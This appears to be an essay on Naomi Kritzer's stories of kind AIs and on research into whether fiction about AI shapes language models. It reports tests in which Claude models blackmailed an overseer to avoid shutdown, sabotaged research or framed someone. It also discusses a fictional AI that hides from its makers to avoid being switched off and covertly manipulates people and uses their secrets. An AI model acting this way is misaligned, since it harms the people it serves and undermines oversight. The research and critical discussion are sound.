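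The AI in the story does, however, hide from its makers because they might switch it off. Researchers would expect a capable system with almost any goal to have a reason to do the same, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Kritzer makes the behaviour sympathetic by giving it to a narrator who is trying to help Stacy.

Abelique, the app in "Better Living Through Algorithms", comes closer to deliberate alignment, since a laboratory gave it the goal of making people happy. Such a broad goal worries safety researchers because a system could satisfy it in ways nobody wanted. Abelique pursues the goal sensibly, by getting people to draw and see friends. Kritzer doesn't explain how the laboratory managed this, which would be the hard part in reality.

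### Kritzer's case for brighter futures

In 2025, Kat Kourbeti interviewed Kritzer for the *Strange Horizons* magazine podcast and asked whether she intentionally takes a positive view. Kritzer said that she prefers thinking about "at least somewhat brighter futures" to thinking about horrifying ones. She saw a place for cautionary tales but thought that "a depressing number of people" miss their point, and mentioned the joke in which a technology company proudly launches the Torment Nexus from the novel *Please Don't Build the Torment Nexus*. She also saw much value in showing "possibilities that look like something we could achieve".

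Kritzer was talking about the future in general, and none of her examples was about a kind AI. She praised David Brin's novel *The Postman*, in which survivors of a nuclear war start to rebuild civilisation by restoring the mail. She said she wrote "The Year Without Sunshine", about neighbours who keep a disabled woman alive through a disaster, partly because so many disaster stories treat disabled people as expendable.

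Even when Kritzer discussed *Chaos on CatNet*, the better future she described was for Minneapolis, the city where it is set. She was revising the novel in May 2020 when a police officer murdered George Floyd there. Fires over the following days destroyed places her characters visit, including a science fiction bookshop. A friend advised her to rebuild the shop in the book and "make the Minneapolis you wanna see". She did, and she also reconsidered how she had written about policing.

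Her argument works better for a city than for CheshireCat, because people can rebuild a bookshop or change how they run a police force, but a reader can't make a chat site become conscious and friendly. The most achievable part of "Better Living Through Algorithms" is the ending, where former users paint together in the park without the app.

Some readers value Kritzer's AI stories mainly as a change from evil machines. The blog Broken Engines, which gave "Better Living Through Algorithms" three stars, said that people are "conditioned to always imagine Thinking Machines as A Bad Thing" and called the habit "tiresome and irritating". Weeks expressed similar relief in the remark about the singularity, though it may have been a joke. But readers who are already tired of evil machines don't need persuading, so such reviews provide little evidence about whether the stories change minds.

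Hopeful stories may also be at a disadvantage. *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, a paper on how people judge support from chatbots, cites research showing that negative information usually attracts more attention and influences people more than positive information. If that applies to fiction, a friendly AI like CheshireCat won't fully offset a hostile one like Skynet. The Texas survey is a little more encouraging for Kritzer. The three works that most people rated as realistic were *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot*, and the most common view of each was that it portrayed AI as partly positive and partly negative. Nader and colleagues think that such balanced stories may be the ones that influence people. Kritzer's portrayal of CheshireCat, a loyal friend who also does serious harm, would fit that description.

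To encourage more hopeful stories, the Future of Life Institute runs a competition for imagining worlds with friendly AI and helped to set up a contest for television scripts. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves everyone's needs equally and a rare murder shakes the residents' confidence. Vicsek and Pinter would also welcome more ambitious visions, with new ways of living together and not just better appliances. Kritzer's AIs usually work on a smaller scale. Getting Stacy a therapist and Linnea a sketchbook improves their lives but leaves society much as it was. The students in Budapest could already imagine AI making daily life easier, but had more trouble imagining how it might change society for the better.

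### What a machine with feelings can hide

Jo Lindsay Walton, a researcher at the Sussex Digital Humanities Lab, doubts that kinder machines would help at all. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an essay in *SFRA Review*, opens with a thought experiment. Massacres take place every day near your home, and you discover a popular kind of story that asks you to sympathise with the killers' weapons. The storytellers say these stories are mostly for fun but also raise serious questions, such as what would happen if "we" lost control of the weapons.

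The weapons stand for AI. Walton is partly concerned with its use in war, but mainly with the AI industry, which Walton thinks deepens inequality and damages the environment. Walton argues that instead of addressing these harms, science fiction about AI mostly repeats the last century's questions about whether a machine can feel or love and whether it will rebel.

The objection is partly technical. In machine learning, a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its output fits its training data, the text and other material it learns from. People choose the data and the measure of success, and decide how to use the result. Stories of a machine that wakes up and teaches itself leave those people out. They also encourage anthropomorphism, attributing human feelings, motives or inner life to something that may lack them. Walton accepts that some of this is unavoidable, but thinks many of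 AI's harms have no human equivalent. A lending system can treat one group unfairly without hatred, so a reader who looks for a villain may miss the problem.

Walton sees the same problem in stories about kind machines, such as Holli Mintzer's "Tomorrow Is Waiting" (2011), in which a bored student accidentally creates a conscious Kermit the Frog for a class assignment. Walton enjoys the choice of Kermit but thinks the story draws attention away from whether people can govern technology and towards how nice it would be if the Muppets were real. "Cat Pictures Please" also features an AI that becomes conscious by accident, and it has much of the same charm, so the criticism seems to apply to it too.

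Walton doesn't discuss that story or the CatNet novels, however. The only Kritzer work in the essay is "Better Living Through Algorithms", which Walton groups with other stories about apps and platforms that manage people's lives. Walton thinks these stories engage more directly with the real effects of machine learning. Many of them portray such systems as cruel or deadening, but Walton counts Kritzer's among those whose view is more "mixed and ambiguous". That seems fair, since the story doesn't depend on Abelique having an inner life and covers workplace pressure, privacy and advertising, though not the app's training data or energy use.

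The criticism only partly fits the earlier story. "Cat Pictures Please" is about a company's search engine that reads private data and secretly changes what people see, and Walton's own list of harms includes loss of privacy and personal autonomy. But because the AI narrates the story, whether its power seems acceptable depends on whether it is nice, and the company's interests get little attention. *Chaos on CatNet* has a similar problem because it blames the manipulation on an unscrupulous AI, which a better AI helps to stop. A real app could manipulate people in much the same way because its owners profit from compulsive use.

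When Kritzer asks whether CheshireCat deserves to be treated as a person, she isn't trying to explain machine learning. Walton acknowledges that many AI stories are written for fun or are about human society, but doubts that they are always good guides to society either. The essay relies on close reading and doesn't measure what readers take from the stories. The Texas survey offers some indirect support for the idea that fiction draws attention away from AI's harms. People who found AI in entertainment realistic were less likely to say that AI could replace jobs or run surveillance. But their views may not have come from fiction.

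Researchers could test whether the kind AI in Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please" changes what people believe about real AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a suitable design. People answer questions about AI, read a packet of articles that describe a system in either human or plain technical terms, and then answer again. Another group reads about severe risks to society. A similar study could put Kritzer's story in one packet and an AI takeover story in another.

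## Whether stories about good AI change AI systems

The narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" takes its idea of how to behave from a short story. Some AI researchers think fiction shapes real AI systems too, although these systems don't choose what they are trained on. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude run on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of human writing. If much of that writing shows AIs deceiving people and resisting shutdown, a model may learn that this is how an AI behaves. Stories about benevolent AIs could therefore improve how models behave, even if they never changed a human reader's mind.

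### From training data to a character

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in its training data, which can include novels, news articles, forum arguments and plot summaries. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might teach the model about characters. A person's traits, values and style stay much the same from one document to the next, so a model can predict text better if it works out what sort of person is speaking. On this hypothesis, the model learns to imitate many "personas", including those of fictional machines.

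Developers then train the model on conversations so that it responds as a helpful assistant. This training selects and blends personas that the model can already imitate, and the assistant inherits some of their values. If this training doesn't cover a situation well, the model may fall back on whatever its training data suggest an AI would do. Researchers call the result they fear "self-fulfilling misalignment", because warnings and stories about dangerous AI would help to produce it.

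### Anthropic's stories

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to find out why earlier Claude models had behaved so badly in certain tests. Each test places the model in an invented organisation and gives it a goal and an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In the best-known test, the model learns that it will soon be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), and models from several other companies did so in about 80%. Two more tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the model misbehaved.

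Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's later training had accidentally encouraged this behavior. They concluded that the main problem was that nearly all the safety training had used ordinary chat, while the tests had the model acting on its own with tools such as email. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as it expected an AI character would. Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which fits that explanation. They wrote that the model had "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

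To change those expectations, the researchers had a language model write new stories. They gave it Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and asked for fiction about a superintelligent AI that lives up to it. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other tests. The researchers trained one model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories and then on general chat, and a comparison model on the chat alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less. Felton (2026) reports in *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil* that research sabotage fell from over 65% to around 45% in one test.

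A second set of about 12,000 stories showed AIs with what the researchers call good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes what they think and feel. When the researchers added these stories to documents about the constitution, misconduct was 1.3 to 3 times lower than with the documents alone. They believe stories help because narration can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. But they aren't sure that the psychological material matters, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

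Some of the study's largest improvements didn't come from stories alone, or from stories at all.

| Training added | Test | Misconduct without it | Misconduct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | Research sabotage | over 65% | about 45% |
| Constitution documents and stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas, no stories | Average of all three tests | 22% | about zero |

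In the advice training, a user faces the dilemma and Claude helps them think it through. That experiment started from a finished version of Claude, while the story experiments started from a model that had only learned to predict text, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

The Next Web confused Anthropic's stories with another experiment when it wrote that the stories put AI characters in the same kind of dilemma as the tests and had them choose better. In that experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on close imitations of the tests. Although the AI behaved properly in every example, misconduct only fell from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. This supports the researchers' view that a model needs to learn why an action is right, which fiction might be good at showing.

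### Tests outside Anthropic

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch so that they could control the material about AI in each one's training text. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including material about evil machines like HAL. For two more, they added about 1% of machine-written documents to the ordinary text, with AIs behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

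The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. Some scenarios matched the added documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of those documents.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, matched scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
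| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

This is the best evidence that writing about AI affects how a model behaves, and the good examples had by far the largest effect. The harm from bad examples is less clear. The model with extra bad examples did about as badly as random guessing, which would score 50%, and the extra text made no difference on the other scenarios.

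The good examples still helped after the models were trained as assistants. When Tice and colleagues told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read extra bad examples throughout its training also did better than the ordinary one, choosing badly 21% of the time. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But a model given the bad examples only near the end chose badly 42% of the time, even after assistant training. Reading about bad AI therefore doesn't always make a model behave worse.

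The results for fiction itself were disappointing. The successful documents included some science fiction passages and film plots, but the researchers had written them all around the test scenarios. In a side experiment, they tried nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous artificial being and more than 5,000 pieces of older fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, loyal AI companion for Huck. Both sets did much worse than the targeted documents, which Tice and colleagues report as "negative results". They point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a gentle adventure to a high-stakes decision. Larger models might do better, since theirs were far behind the best current systems. Their models also answered only multiple-choice questions.

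Minder and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, but inserted short moral reflections in an assistant's voice into about a tenth of the documents. The models made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas only if the reflections were there from the start. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit by adding good examples in the last tenth of training. If Tice and colleagues are right, a company can largely offset decades of stories about killer robots by adding its own material late in training. If early training data matters more, the fiction already on the web will be harder to counteract.

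A model can also pick up habits from stories that contain no AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained existing models on thousands of very short machine-written stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the 6,000 stories in one set, someone insults a helpful character, who then gives subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. A model trained on this set did the same in 16% of conversations with a rude user, and never with a polite one. Without those 100 stories, the rate was below 1%.

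The same researchers found that when a helpful character and a dismissive one each had an odd verbal habit, the model picked up the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive one's about 10%. Models may therefore be more likely to pick up a likeable character's faults than a villain's.

### Doubts about the argument

Nobody has traced Claude's blackmail to a particular novel or film. The experiment with names suggests that Claude behaved worse when it dropped its usual character, but it doesn't show where the replacement character came from. The success of stories about good AI also doesn't prove that stories about bad AI caused the problem. In a public statement quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which could include news reports, forum posts and warnings from safety researchers.

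The press coverage tended to narrow this to novelists and screenwriters. Ars Technica ran the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), and Felton joked that the culprit was "science fiction writers". Felton also mentioned that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said the company had trained its models on their work without permission or payment. The Next Web called the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete, and pointed out that the internet produces stories about evil AI faster than Anthropic can write replies.

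Critics say that the writing of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of dangerous AI, could help to cause what it warns about. The group replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that there are already thousands of stories about good and bad AIs, so one more hardly matters. If the problem turned out to be real, the group would rather have companies filter their training data than have everyone stop discussing the danger. Tice and colleagues found that filtering helped somewhat, but adding examples of good AI worked better.

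Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. His writing helped to inspire Tice and colleagues' experiment, which makes the idea less hypothetical for small models but doesn't show how much fiction contributes to the behaviour of a large commercial one.

It is also unclear how far any improvement spreads. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude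 Why* on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, and these models score zero on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such a score doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

### What a model might learn from Kritzer's AI

Kritzer's connection to this research is only an analogy. Nobody in the debate appears to have mentioned her, and no researcher seems to have tested how her stories affect a model. "Cat Pictures Please" has been online since 2015, so language models have probably trained on it, but it is a tiny part of their training data. The experiments with good AI stories also used machine-written or rewritten fiction, and Anthropic's stories followed a company's principles, while Kritzer wrote hers to entertain people.

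In some ways, Kritzer's story resembles what Kutasov and colleagues were looking for. The narrator explains its reasoning, looks for a moral code and changes its approach when its schemes prove unreliable. But a model that imitated the narrator would also learn to meddle in secret. Anthropic's blackmail test checks whether an AI will use someone's private life against them to avoid being shut down. Kritzer's narrator hides to avoid being switched off and, separately, exploits Bob's secret. It means well, but a developer would not want a model to learn either habit.

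*Story Imprinting* gives a reason to take this more seriously, despite the character's charm. Kritzer's AI is a chatty narrator who wants to help people with their jobs, relationships and depression, so it resembles a chatbot much more than Skynet does. If the finding about helpful characters holds for published fiction, a model would copy Kritzer's AI, including its belief that it needn't ask permission, more readily than it would copy an obvious villain.

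A developer could rewrite the story so that the AI asks Stacy whether she wants help and leaves Bob's secret alone. Anthropic's instructions for its training documents forbid any example of Claude acting against its constitution, in case the model learns from it. That rule is sensible for training data, but it would remove most of Kritzer's plot. A kind story can also teach the wrong lesson. Kritzer's narrator, for example, likes that people obey the AI in "Maneki Neko".
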